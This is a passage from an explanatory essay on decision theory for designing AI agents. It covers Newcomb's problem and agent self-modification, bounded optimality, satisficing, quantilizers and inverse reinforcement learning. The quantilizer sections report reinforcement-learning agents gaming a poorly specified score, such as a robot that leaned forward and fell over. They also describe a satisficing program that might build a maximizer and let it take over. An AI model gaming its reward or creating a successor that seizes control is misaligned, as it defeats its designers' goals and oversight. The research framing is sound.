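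The best agent to build, judged by a given standard for decisions, may not be one that uses that standard to decide. Suppose an engineer who accepts R_CDT finishes an agent on Tuesday. On Wednesday a predictor examines it and puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses on Thursday. With the usual payoffs, and a predictor that is right about any design 99 percent of the time, a one-boxing design has an expected payoff of 990,000 and a two-boxing design 11,000.

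An evidential decision theorist gets these same numbers when choosing between the boxes, but here they measure causal effects, because Tuesday's design helps to cause Wednesday's prediction. R_CDT therefore requires the engineer to build an agent that doesn't follow P_CDT. By Thursday the box is already full or empty, so R_CDT implies that the agent's rational act is to take both boxes. The two verdicts are consistent because the engineer's act and the agent's act have different effects.

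The one-box design is better whenever the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 50.05 percent, because then 1,000,000a > 1,000,000(1 − a) + 1,000. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate about every design, an agent that looks like a one-boxer and then takes both boxes can't do better than a real one-boxer, because it would have to fool the predictor more than 98.9 percent of the time.

### Predictions that the design doesn't affect

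"Son of CDT" is a nickname for the procedure that an agent following P_CDT would choose as its own replacement. This procedure takes one box when the prediction depends on the agent's new code and both boxes when it depends on the old code. Suppose the agent rewrites its code on Tuesday, but a predictor copied the old code on Monday and bases its prediction on that copy. The rewrite can't change the prediction, so taking both boxes is still worth 1,000 more. This is true even if the predictor doesn't read the copy until Friday, so the date of the prediction doesn't matter by itself.

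The same limit applies to copies of the agent. Schwarz describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between Twinky and her clone. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison, and if both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. An agent that rewrites its own code and then makes a copy should program itself to stay silent, because the new code determines what both of them do. If it made the copy before the rewrite, the new code affects only its own choice, and it gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the copy does.

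*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that this limit can leave an agent worse off. In its example, a blackmailer obtains the agent's original code before the agent can rewrite it. An agent that follows P_CDT, or any procedure it would adopt to replace P_CDT, sees paying as the best option.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory, finds the cutoff arbitrary. He thinks it counts against causal decision theory that its followers would abandon it, and that they would replace it with something so inelegant. Garfinkel agrees that this is some intuitive evidence against R_CDT but thinks it is weak, since philosophers don't usually reject utilitarianism just because utilitarians might do more good by following other rules.

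The comparison with ethics supports only part of Garfinkel's argument. The tennis player's obsession makes him play worse, so he fails by his own standard. An agent that follows P_CDT makes no mistakes by the standard of R_CDT, but it ends up poorer because the predictor responds to the kind of agent it is. Railton's argument shows that a correct standard can recommend abandoning it, but doesn't show that R_CDT is the correct standard.

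### Whether functional decision theory is a rival

Functional decision theorists recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem even after the prediction has been made. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) finds that Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory's success in several ways, including the utility its followers get, the average result if a dilemma recurs, and results in worlds other than the agent's own. He thinks they most often want the theory that would bring an agent the most utility over its lifetime, which is a standard for choosing a procedure. Causal and evidential decision theorists propose standards for acts, so he concludes that functional decision theorists are answering a different question.

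MacAskill adds that functional decision theory isn't obviously the best procedure either. In a world where people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, almost any other procedure would be better. And no human brain could do the calculations for any of these theories all day. He prefers to judge acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by its expected effects, which he calls global causal decision theory. On this view, defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can often tell what sort of person you are.

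Supporters of functional decision theory describe it both as a decision procedure and as a criterion of rightness. Soares and Fallenstein want an "idealized decision procedure" that artificial systems could approximate. Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents the theory as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory, the leading "theories of rational action". Bensinger says that researchers at the institute care mainly about the criterion of rightness.

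They could combine the two by holding that an act is rational if the best procedure would select it. Rule consequentialists have a similar view in ethics: they judge rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. A criterion of this kind does compete with R_CDT, because the two give opposite verdicts on the same act. MacAskill's charge therefore applies only if functional decision theory is purely a proposal about procedures. (He calls such criteria "indirect". The word can mislead, because Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, uses "indirect utilitarianism" for views like Railton's, which distinguish a decision procedure from a criterion of rightness.)

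Even so, functional decision theory isn't always the procedure a designer would choose. In an example of Schwarz's, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. An engineer designing the son would want him not to have children, since nothing in the son's design affects what his father did. Schwarz seems clearly right that the theory's followers can do worse because it takes into account more than the consequences of their own dispositions.

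In one of MacAskill's cases, functional decision theory agrees with what an agent's designer would want. Suppose Scots tend to take one box, English people tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. Because the predictor isn't simulating anyone's reasoning, on the most natural reading a functional decision theorist takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the intuition in favor of one-boxing was supposed to motivate it. But a designer who can't change the agent's nationality would also want it to take both. The case is therefore a problem for people who accept the theory because one-boxing feels right, but it is little problem for those who care about how the theory's followers fare.

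He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It could be computing the negative of each answer, or the same answer in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". If a predictor's simulation is ambiguous in this way, so is what functional decision theory recommends. The engineer who accepts R_CDT doesn't face this problem, because they only need to know whether changing the design would change the prediction.

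### How to measure success

Bensinger replies to the critics by appealing to what Greene, in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), calls a "success-first" approach, which judges a theory of rational choice by how its followers fare. Greene traces the idea to several philosophers. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Edward McClennen wrote in 1990 that rationality should be a capacity and not a liability. Christopher Meacham wrote in 2010 that if one theory's followers generally end up richer than another's, that is a reason to prefer the first theory, though not a conclusive one.

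Greene compares decision theorists to scientists who test a drug. An experimenter could vary which act people perform while holding fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the contents of the box. Taking both boxes would then always bring $1,000 more than taking one. Or the experimenter could vary which decision theory people follow and let the predictor examine them. Followers of a one-boxing theory would then usually get $1,000,000, and followers of a two-boxing theory $1,000. Greene concludes that the dispute is about what the experiment should vary, and that both experiments can use the ordinary notion of cause.

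This explains why intelligent people disagree, but not who is right. Both experiments would give the results Greene describes, but those results don't show which experiment bears on what a person should do now. Greene thinks rationality applies first to dispositions to choose, but most contributors to the collection that includes Greene's essay think it applies first to choices, according to *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the collection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

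Schwarz accepts that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory, and that an engineer should take this into account. But he would rather test a theory by its results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. By that test, selfish agents who follow causal decision theory generally do better, although he admits he can't prove that this is the right test.

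Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for functional decision theory only on "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists won't count Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. He sees no neutral definition of fairness on which the theory always wins.

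Schwarz also points out that an engineer can make an agent cooperate by changing its utility function instead of its decision theory. Suppose Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own. If the clone stays silent, the two sentences total 2 years if Twinky stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they total 10 either way. Staying silent is never worse and may be better, so a causal decision theorist can recommend it. Twinky would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

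### The person in front of the boxes

Suppose a woman is standing in front of the boxes an hour after the predictor left. The three standards agree about what disposition she should have had before the prediction, but disagree about what she should do now.

| Standard for a rational act | Best disposition before the prediction | Opaque box closed | Million visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best expected effects (R_CDT) | take one box | take both | take both |
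| Best news (evidential) | take one box | take one | take both |
| What the most successful procedure would select | take one box | take one | take one |

Someone who accepts R_CDT can tell her that taking both boxes will leave her $1,000 better off whatever is in the opaque box. A friend who could see into it would agree. But defenders of R_CDT have to accept that people who choose rationally here will usually be poorer than those who don't, and that an hour ago she should, if she could, have made herself into someone who would now act irrationally. MacAskill is comfortable with this, and regards taking one box as an irrational act that results from a rational disposition.

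A success-first theorist can't tell her that taking one box will cause her to be richer. If she can see the million, taking only that box leaves her $1,000 poorer than taking both. The theorist can say that people who act this way usually find a million to take. But that gives her a reason to take one box now only if an act is rational because the best procedure would select it, and a defender of R_CDT rejects that condition. *Rationality and Success* (Greene 2013) identifies the disputed assumption as the demand that agents privilege their perspective at the time of decision.

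Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory. But good news isn't always something we should bring about. If a predictor examined the daughter years ago, teaching her the theory today can't put $1 million in the box and may cost her $1,000. MacAskill says that if he knew what was in the boxes and she didn't, he would hope she followed causal decision theory.

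MacAskill's Bomb case has higher stakes. A person must take one of two open boxes. Taking Left sets off a bomb that will certainly burn them to death, while Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that they would take Right. According to a note, it did predict Right. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and the person, who is alone in the universe, will never face another prediction. Functional decision theorists recommend taking Left.

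If dying is as bad as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of D/10²⁴ dollars before the prediction, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶. But the person choosing can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks that someone who is certain what each option will lead to should take the better one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs.

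Abram Demski, who defends a related updateless theory, replies in a comment on the essay that the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility before any observations. He argues that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities in MacAskill's own description. Another commenter points out that the description leaves out what the simulated person saw. If the simulation saw no bomb in Left, the best policy is to take Left when it looks empty and Right when there is a bomb. The two sides disagree only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

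MacAskill says that judging choices by earlier probabilities would mean ordering avocado because you used to expect to like it better, even after finding that you prefer hummus. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you learn, and the best policy is to order whichever you turn out to prefer. This seems a good answer, but it doesn't carry over to the bomb, because the person who takes Left burns to death following a policy that can no longer help them, whereas the person who orders hummus gets the sandwich they prefer.

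### What an engineer can conclude

An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute before designing an agent. If a predictor will examine the finished agent, all three standards favor building one that takes one box. They also favor building two copies to cooperate if the copies will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. An engineer who accepts R_CDT therefore has no general reason to build agents that follow P_CDT. Garfinkel says that the few supporters of causal decision theory he knows don't advocate building AI systems that consistently act on it. An agent's success with predictors is evidence that it was a good agent to build, but doesn't show that each of its acts was rational.

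The standards are less certain to agree when other agents' predictions or choices resemble the engineer's own reasoning but don't depend on the design. An engineer who accepts R_CDT will ignore such resemblances, while one who accepts functional decision theory may build an agent that acts on them. While discussing these cases, Garfinkel became less sure how far the standards agree about them.

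## Implementing choices with limited computation

An engineer can accept a standard for good decisions and still have reason to build an agent that doesn't apply it. In Newcomb's problem, the reason is that a predictor examines the agent. A more common reason is that the agent may not have enough time or memory to apply the standard.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon calls behavior substantively rational when it suits the person's goals and circumstances, and procedurally rational when it comes from appropriate deliberation. One of his examples is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Given the prices and nutritional requirements, there is only one right answer, and an economist can work it out knowing nothing about the shopper except the goal. Judging the shopper's procedural rationality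 also requires knowing how the shopper looks for the answer.

The distinction matters most when the right answer is hard to find. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare, which would take nearly two years at a billion routes a second. Better algorithms can handle many more cities, but the computation required still tends to grow steeply with the size of the problem. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems should be about efficient ways to find good solutions. Expert chess players, for example, recognize familiar patterns of pieces, seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, and stop searching when a move looks good enough.

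### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian define Simon's idea exactly. They start from two standards they find unhelpful. The first is perfect rationality, which requires an agent to take the best act at every instant. No real agent can do this in an interesting environment, because computing takes time. The second is "calculative rationality", which requires an agent to eventually return the act that would have been best when it started computing, so a chess program can meet it and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

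They propose to compare whole programs instead of acts. The designer has a machine M, a set of environments **E** with a probability for each, and a utility function over histories of the environment. The value of a program l, written V(l, M, **E**), is the expected utility of the history that results from running l on M. A bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that M can run.

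Some program always meets this standard, because the only candidates are programs that the machine can run. The best of them need not calculate expected utilities.

A small example from their paper has three procedures and a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. An agent with no recommendation by the deadline gets nothing.

| Procedure | Expected reward if it finishes | Running time | Chance of finishing | Value |
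| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.3 | 0.21 |

The slow procedure gives the best recommendations, but the medium one is the best choice for this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the values become 0.18, 0.375 and 0.455, so the slow procedure is best. The agent's utilities are the same on both machines, so an observer who saw it make worse choices on the slower one would be wrong to conclude that its utilities were different.

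Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that reads zip codes on letters and has to finish each letter before the next arrives. It could use any of 40 neural networks with different running times. When roughly six letters arrived per minute, running several networks in sequence, starting with fast ones to have an answer to fall back on, did about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The 7 percent is only an illustration, because the simulation assumed a particular relation between running time and accuracy.

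Limits on computing can change what agents should expect from each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, mutual defection is the only equilibrium for players with unlimited reasoning power. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that players with sufficiently limited memory also have an equilibrium in which they almost always cooperate.

The main difficulty is finding the bounded-optimal program. Russell and Subramanian can construct it for simple machines that run procedures in sequence, but they say they can't yet identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. Which program is optimal also depends on the probabilities the designer assigns to different environments. A mail-sorting program that is optimal for the expected mix of letters might do poorly if the post office starts to handle parcels.

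Psychologists apply the same idea to people under the name "resource rationality". In Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's version, a researcher specifies a task, the mental operations available to a person, and the time and effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out which procedure best balances good results against time and effort, and checks whether people behave as if they used it. An apparent bias may be a side effect of a procedure that saves time and effort.

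An experiment that Simon describes shows the appeal and the main weakness of resource-rational explanations. People see a random sequence of symbols, 70 percent X's and 30 percent O's, and try to predict the next one. Always saying X would be right 70 percent of the time. Instead, people say X on about 70 percent of trials, which makes them right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. A resource-rational explanation might be that they recall one earlier symbol at random and repeat it. Recalling three and going with the majority would raise their accuracy only to about 61 percent, which may not be worth the effort. But once someone has noticed that X is more common, always saying X requires no recall, so the explanation works only if that rule is somehow unavailable or unappealing. Simon's simpler explanation is that people act as though the sequence had a pattern and try to extend it.

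### Choosing by checklist

A used-car buyer might first rule out everything above a certain price, then look for a manual transmission, then for a sports car. *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) studies this procedure, called choosing by checklist. Each item on the checklist is a property that an option either has or lacks. At each step the buyer drops every option without the property, unless that would leave no options.

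Take eight cars, numbered from 1, the worst, to 8, the best. Three properties are enough to pick the best car from any selection of them:

1. The car is 5, 6, 7 or 8.
2. The car is 3, 4, 7 or 8.
3. The car is 2, 4, 6 or 8.

If the lot has only cars 3, 5 and 6, the first property removes car 3. Neither remaining car has the second property, so both stay. The third property removes car 5, and the buyer chooses car 6.

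Three yes-or-no properties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of answers, one for each car. Twenty properties give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns, enough to order a million options. Mandler and colleagues prove that an agent with n levels of preference never needs more than k properties, where k is the smallest whole number for which 2ᵏ ≥ n. They also prove that a shorter list is not enough if the agent has to choose correctly from every pair.

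The buyer's choices fit a utility function, and the paper gives a formula for it. A car gets 1/3 if it has the first property, 1/9 if it has the second and 1/27 if it has the third. Multiplied by 27, the totals for cars 1 to 8 are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12 and 13. The formula works because each property is worth more than all the later ones together, just as an earlier item on the checklist overrides the later ones. The buyer always chooses the highest-scoring car available without adding up any scores. As with the lookup table for umbrellas, we shouldn't assume that the buyer stores the utility function somewhere. People and organizations do use checklists, though, unlike that table.

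The scores are only ordinal, so the jump from 4 to 9 between cars 4 and 5 doesn't show that the buyer sees a large difference between them.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd praise such simple rules as "fast and frugal" and contrast them with utility maximization, which they think would require supernatural powers of reasoning. Mandler and colleagues reply that checklists are a fast and frugal way to maximize utility. They extend the result to shoppers who trade one good against another. A later item on a checklist can never outweigh an earlier one, but a single property can include a trade-off, such as "costs under $8,000, or under $9,000 with a manual transmission". With enough properties of this kind, a checklist can reproduce the choices of any utility maximizer from any finite set of options.

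This shows that a short checklist exists, but someone still has to write it. In the example, the second property groups cars 3 and 4 with cars 7 and 8, which may have nothing visible in common. With a million options, each property in the shortest checklist covers about half of them, and working out which half requires already knowing the ranking. Mandler and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest list may not be the easiest to use. They discuss a rule for treating young children with pneumonia, in which a doctor first rules out a certain antibiotic if the child has had a fever for less than two days, then rules it out if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. A single property covering all the correct combinations of child and treatment could replace this rule, but a doctor would find the three steps much easier to follow.

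### Stopping at good enough

A checklist user compares all the options, while a satisficer (Simon's term) looks at them one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Rubinstein and Salant complete the satisficer's rule by assuming that a satisficer who finds no good enough option takes the last one.

Imagine that Rosa needs an umbrella and walks down a street with five shops, A to E, each of which sells one model. Only the umbrellas at B and D meet her standard, and on any given day some of the shops may be closed. If she always starts at A, her purchases fit the ranking

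B ≻ D ≻ E ≻ C ≻ A.

She buys from B whenever it is open, because she reaches it before D. If B and D are both closed, she ends up with the umbrella from the last open shop, so E ranks above C and C above A. Now suppose she moves to the other end of town and starts at E. Her purchases fit a different ranking,

D ≻ B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ E,

although she has the same standard and the umbrellas haven't changed. An observer who has only seen her walk in one direction will think that she prefers B to D and likes A least. In fact, she never compared them. The observer has mistaken a feature of the procedure for a value.

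Rubinstein and Salant give a similar example, in which someone receives a pile of job applications in alphabetical order and picks the top one, ignoring the contents. An observer who sees only that this person picked candidate A over candidate B could mistake the choice for a preference for A. Shuffling the pile would reveal the mistake. Rubinstein and Salant therefore recommend that economists record the order of the options where they can see it, as on a menu or in a sales brochure. Without the order, economists can conclude at most that Rosa finds B and D both good enough.

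Even with a fixed route, Rosa's purchases fit a ranking only because her standard stays the same. Simon's chess players revise their standards as they learn more about a position. Suppose Rosa instead buys the first umbrella that is cheaper than the first one she sees, and the prices at A, B and C are $30, $25 and $20. If all three shops are open, she buys from B. If A is closed, she sees B's umbrella first and buys from C. No ranking of the umbrellas fits both purchases, because B's and C's umbrellas were available both times.

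Satisficing is sometimes the best that anyone can do. Suppose the quality of each umbrella is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each visit to a shop subtracts 0.02 from Rosa's payoff on the same scale, and the street is very long. If Rosa has found an umbrella of quality t, the next shop has a better one with probability 1 − t, and if it is better, the average improvement is (1 − t)/2. Another visit is worthwhile only if the expected gain, (1 − t)²/2, is more than 0.02, which is true when t is below 0.8. She should therefore stop at the first umbrella with a quality of at least 0.8.

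| Rosa's standard | Average quality | Average number of shops | Quality minus search costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.975 | 20 | 0.575 |

Economists have calculated the best standard for problems like this, but Russell and Subramanian point out that such calculations keep the rest of the agent's design fixed. If Rosa could phone the shops, or learn which ones usually have good stock, another program might beat even the best satisficing rule.

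### Picking at random from the top

Checklists and satisficing save effort, whereas quantilizing is meant to limit the damage when an agent's utility function leaves out something important. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if doing so crashes the market.

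A quantilizer uses a utility function and a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. For example, γ(a) might be the probability that a person in the same position would do a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together have probability q under γ, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. If q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward zero, it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions with nonzero probability under γ.

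Suppose the base distribution makes 1,000 plans equally likely, and the plan with the highest score is harmful in a way that the utility function doesn't capture. A maximizer always picks the harmful plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it picks the harmful one 1% of the time. An agent that drew from the base distribution would pick it 0.1% of the time. If the plans' scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the quantilizer scores 950.5 on average, compared with 1,000 for the maximizer and 500.5 for the agent that draws from the base distribution.

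The quantilizer picks the harmful plan ten times as often as the base distribution does, and ten is also 1/q. This is the most by which it can increase the probability of any action. The probabilities of the actions in the top fraction add up to q, so they have to be divided by q to add up to 1. Actions below the cutoff get a probability of zero. If one action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts, so it gets less than its full share. Writing Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks a, we have, for every action,

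Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution. If the harmful plan does 1,000 units of damage, the expected harm is 1 under the base distribution, 10 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which plan is harmful or why.

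No rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. A rule that guarantees the bound for every possible kind of harm can't give any action a probability above γ(a)/q, because all the harm might come from that action. Within that limit, a rule maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

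An agent can also get a similar guarantee by scoring only ten plans instead of 1,000. It draws the ten from the base distribution and carries out the best of them. It can carry out the harmful plan only if that plan is among the ten, and the chance of that is just under 1 in 100. This advantage disappears when q is very small, because matching a q of one in a million takes about a million draws.

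Quantilizing may also avoid a problem with satisficing. A program that looks for any plan above some threshold could build a maximizer and let it take over, since that would probably meet the threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer is less likely to do this if such a step is very improbable under the base distribution, because quantilizing can raise that probability by a factor of at most 1/q.

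The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it means little if ordinary actions already carry a serious risk. It can also weaken when the agent makes several choices. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent picks a plan from the top tenth three times in a row. The chance of this is 1 in 1,000 under the base distribution, but an agent that quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1 will certainly cause it. If the harm from each choice simply adds up, the expected total is still at most ten times that of the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once restores the bound for all kinds of harm, but the agent then has to evaluate whole sequences.

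Bounding the harm doesn't bound the loss of unplanned benefits either. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an agent's performance into the score it receives and everything the designer left out. Taylor's guarantee requires a limit on how much good the omitted part can do. Suppose half of all ordinary plans do 100 units of unscored good and the other half do 100 units of unscored harm, so the base distribution averages zero. If the harmful plans have the higher scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only those. Expected harm rises from 50 to 100, which the bound allows, but the benefits that offset it are gone.

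Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a two-dimensional robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents gamed the score in all three tasks. The robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, did better on the real goal in every task. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat agents that imitated all the demonstrations, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but this is true only if imitation is not counted as a baseline. LessWrong's wiki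 entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

An agent can have a utility function without maximizing it. A quantilizer stores a utility function and uses it in every decision, but it usually picks an option other than the one with the highest expected utility. Whether or not anyone can build a good one, it is a counterexample to the common inference that an agent will carry out a harmful plan if that plan has the highest expected utility under the agent's utility function.

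### Utility minus the cost of thinking

A defender of maximization can reply that agents with limited resources still maximize utility, after subtracting the utility they lose by spending time and effort on thinking. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard of this kind, which he called "type II" rationality. On this view, Rosa stops at an acceptable umbrella because looking further isn't worth the effort, and any other procedure has a similar explanation.

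If we can choose whatever cost of thinking makes the description fit, the claim is true but uninformative. (The next section shows that all behavior fits some utility function.) The claim becomes informative when we measure the cost separately. Suppose Rosa accepts any umbrella with a quality of at least 0.5. That would be the best standard if each visit cost her (1 − 0.5)²/2 = 0.125. If we time her visits and find that each costs her 0.02, she isn't maximizing quality minus the cost of searching, because a standard of 0.8 would serve her better.

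Russell and Subramanian raise a different problem, which is that working out how long to think about a decision also takes computation, and is often harder than making the decision. An agent can't find the best amount of deliberation for each choice unless this extra calculation uses no resources. They avoid the problem by having the designer choose one program for the many situations the agent will face. The designer may then be maximizing utility with all the computation taken into account, but the resulting program could be a checklist that refers to neither utilities nor computation.

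The objection doesn't apply to quantilizers, because saving computation isn't why they choose at random. A quantilizer may have scored all 1,000 plans and identified the best one. We can correctly describe it as maximizing expected utility over probability distributions, subject to the limit that no action a gets a probability above γ(a)/q. But this limit doesn't come from limited computation, and it changes what we should predict. Given unlimited computation, an agent that had missed the harmful plan only for lack of time would find it and carry it out, while the quantilizer would still have a 1 in 100 chance of picking it.

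## Inferring a utility function from behavior

A maximizer, a satisficer and a quantilizer can have the same utility function and still behave differently. Someone who sees only their behavior has to work out both what each one wants and how it chooses. Computer scientists call this problem "inverse reinforcement learning". In the usual set-up, the observer knows the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent, how those actions change the state, and the agent's policy. The observer then tries to find the reward function behind that policy. "Reward function" here means what the agent is trying to get, not a signal that an engineer uses in training.

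How accurate an inferred reward function must be depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the goal is only to have a machine imitate someone, any reward function that helps it do so is enough. Learning what the person wants requires the person's own reward function.

### What more observation can settle

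Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no choices, just as with vNM utilities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a more serious case. A reward function that gives the same amount for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behavior. An observer can exclude it only by assuming that the agent isn't indifferent to everything, as Savage did with axiom P5.

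More data can reduce other ambiguities. Suppose the walker leaves the umbrella at home when the forecast chance of rain is 10 percent and carries it when the chance is 60 percent. If the best outcome has a utility of 10 and the worst 0, staying dry with the umbrella could have any utility between 4 and 9. If the walker also left it at 15 percent and carried it at 25 percent, the range would narrow to between 7.5 and 8.5.

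New surroundings help too. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose choices are random in a particular way. They prove that observing such agents in sufficiently different environments reveals the reward function up to a constant. Observing them with two different discount factors also works. (A discount factor is the number by which an agent scales down a reward for each step of delay.)

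*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that observing more experts can never be enough to identify the reward function when the environment contains certain variables the agent can't influence, such as the weather for the walker. Suppose the walker has a garden and gets an extra 5 on every rainy day. This adds 5p to the value of carrying the umbrella and 5p to the value of leaving it, so the threshold stays at 20 percent. An observer can therefore predict whether the walker will carry the umbrella without knowing about the garden, but would need to know about it to decide whether to seed the clouds on the walker's behalf. Skalse and Abate find more generally that, under the standard assumptions about how agents choose, the remaining ambiguity does no harm in the environment where the observer learned the reward function,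 but good results aren't guaranteed in a new one.

### Separating wants from mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent gets from rewards to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without that knowledge. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p maps reward functions to policies and contains all the person's rationality, bias and error. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

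"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that the observer knows a person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so its results don't depend on a shortage of data. Its first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p, a map from reward functions to policies, with p(R) = π. The planner that returns π for every reward function proves this. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function.

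Armstrong and Mindermann write out three degenerate pairs that are compatible with any policy:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0). The planner returns π for every reward function, and every reward is 0. On this explanation the walker wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- A greedy maximizer with a reward for whatever the person does, (p_g, R_π). R_π(s, a) is 1 if π takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. The planner p_g picks the action with the largest immediate reward. The walker wants to carry an umbrella on forecasts above 20 percent, and to leave it on the rest, for no further reason.
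- A greedy minimizer with the negated reward, (−p_g, −R_π). Whatever the person does has a reward of −1, everything else has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the smallest. The walker hates each thing they do and does it every time.

The table compares these with the ordinary explanation, using the walker's expected utilities divided by ten.

| Explanation | Forecast of 10%: leave, carry | Forecast of 30%: leave, carry | The walker picks |
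| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.8 | the larger |
| Indifferent planner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | whatever the routine dictates |
| Greedy maximizer | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | the larger |
| Greedy minimizer | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | the smaller |

Every row gives the same policy, but the explanations differ about how to help the walker. Suppose a machine tries to maximize the walker's reward and could build a roof over the whole route. On the ordinary explanation, it should build the roof, because the walker would always stay dry without carrying an umbrella. If the walker wants nothing, the roof is pointless. If the walker has the reward function R_π, the machine should make sure the walker takes the umbrella whenever the forecast is above 20 percent, even if there is a roof. If the walker has the negated version, the machine should hide the umbrella on exactly those days. The greedy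 maximizer's reward function also matters in debates about whether capable AI systems must pursue goals, because it shows that all behavior fits some utility function.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly such a machine could do. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for the true reward function. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

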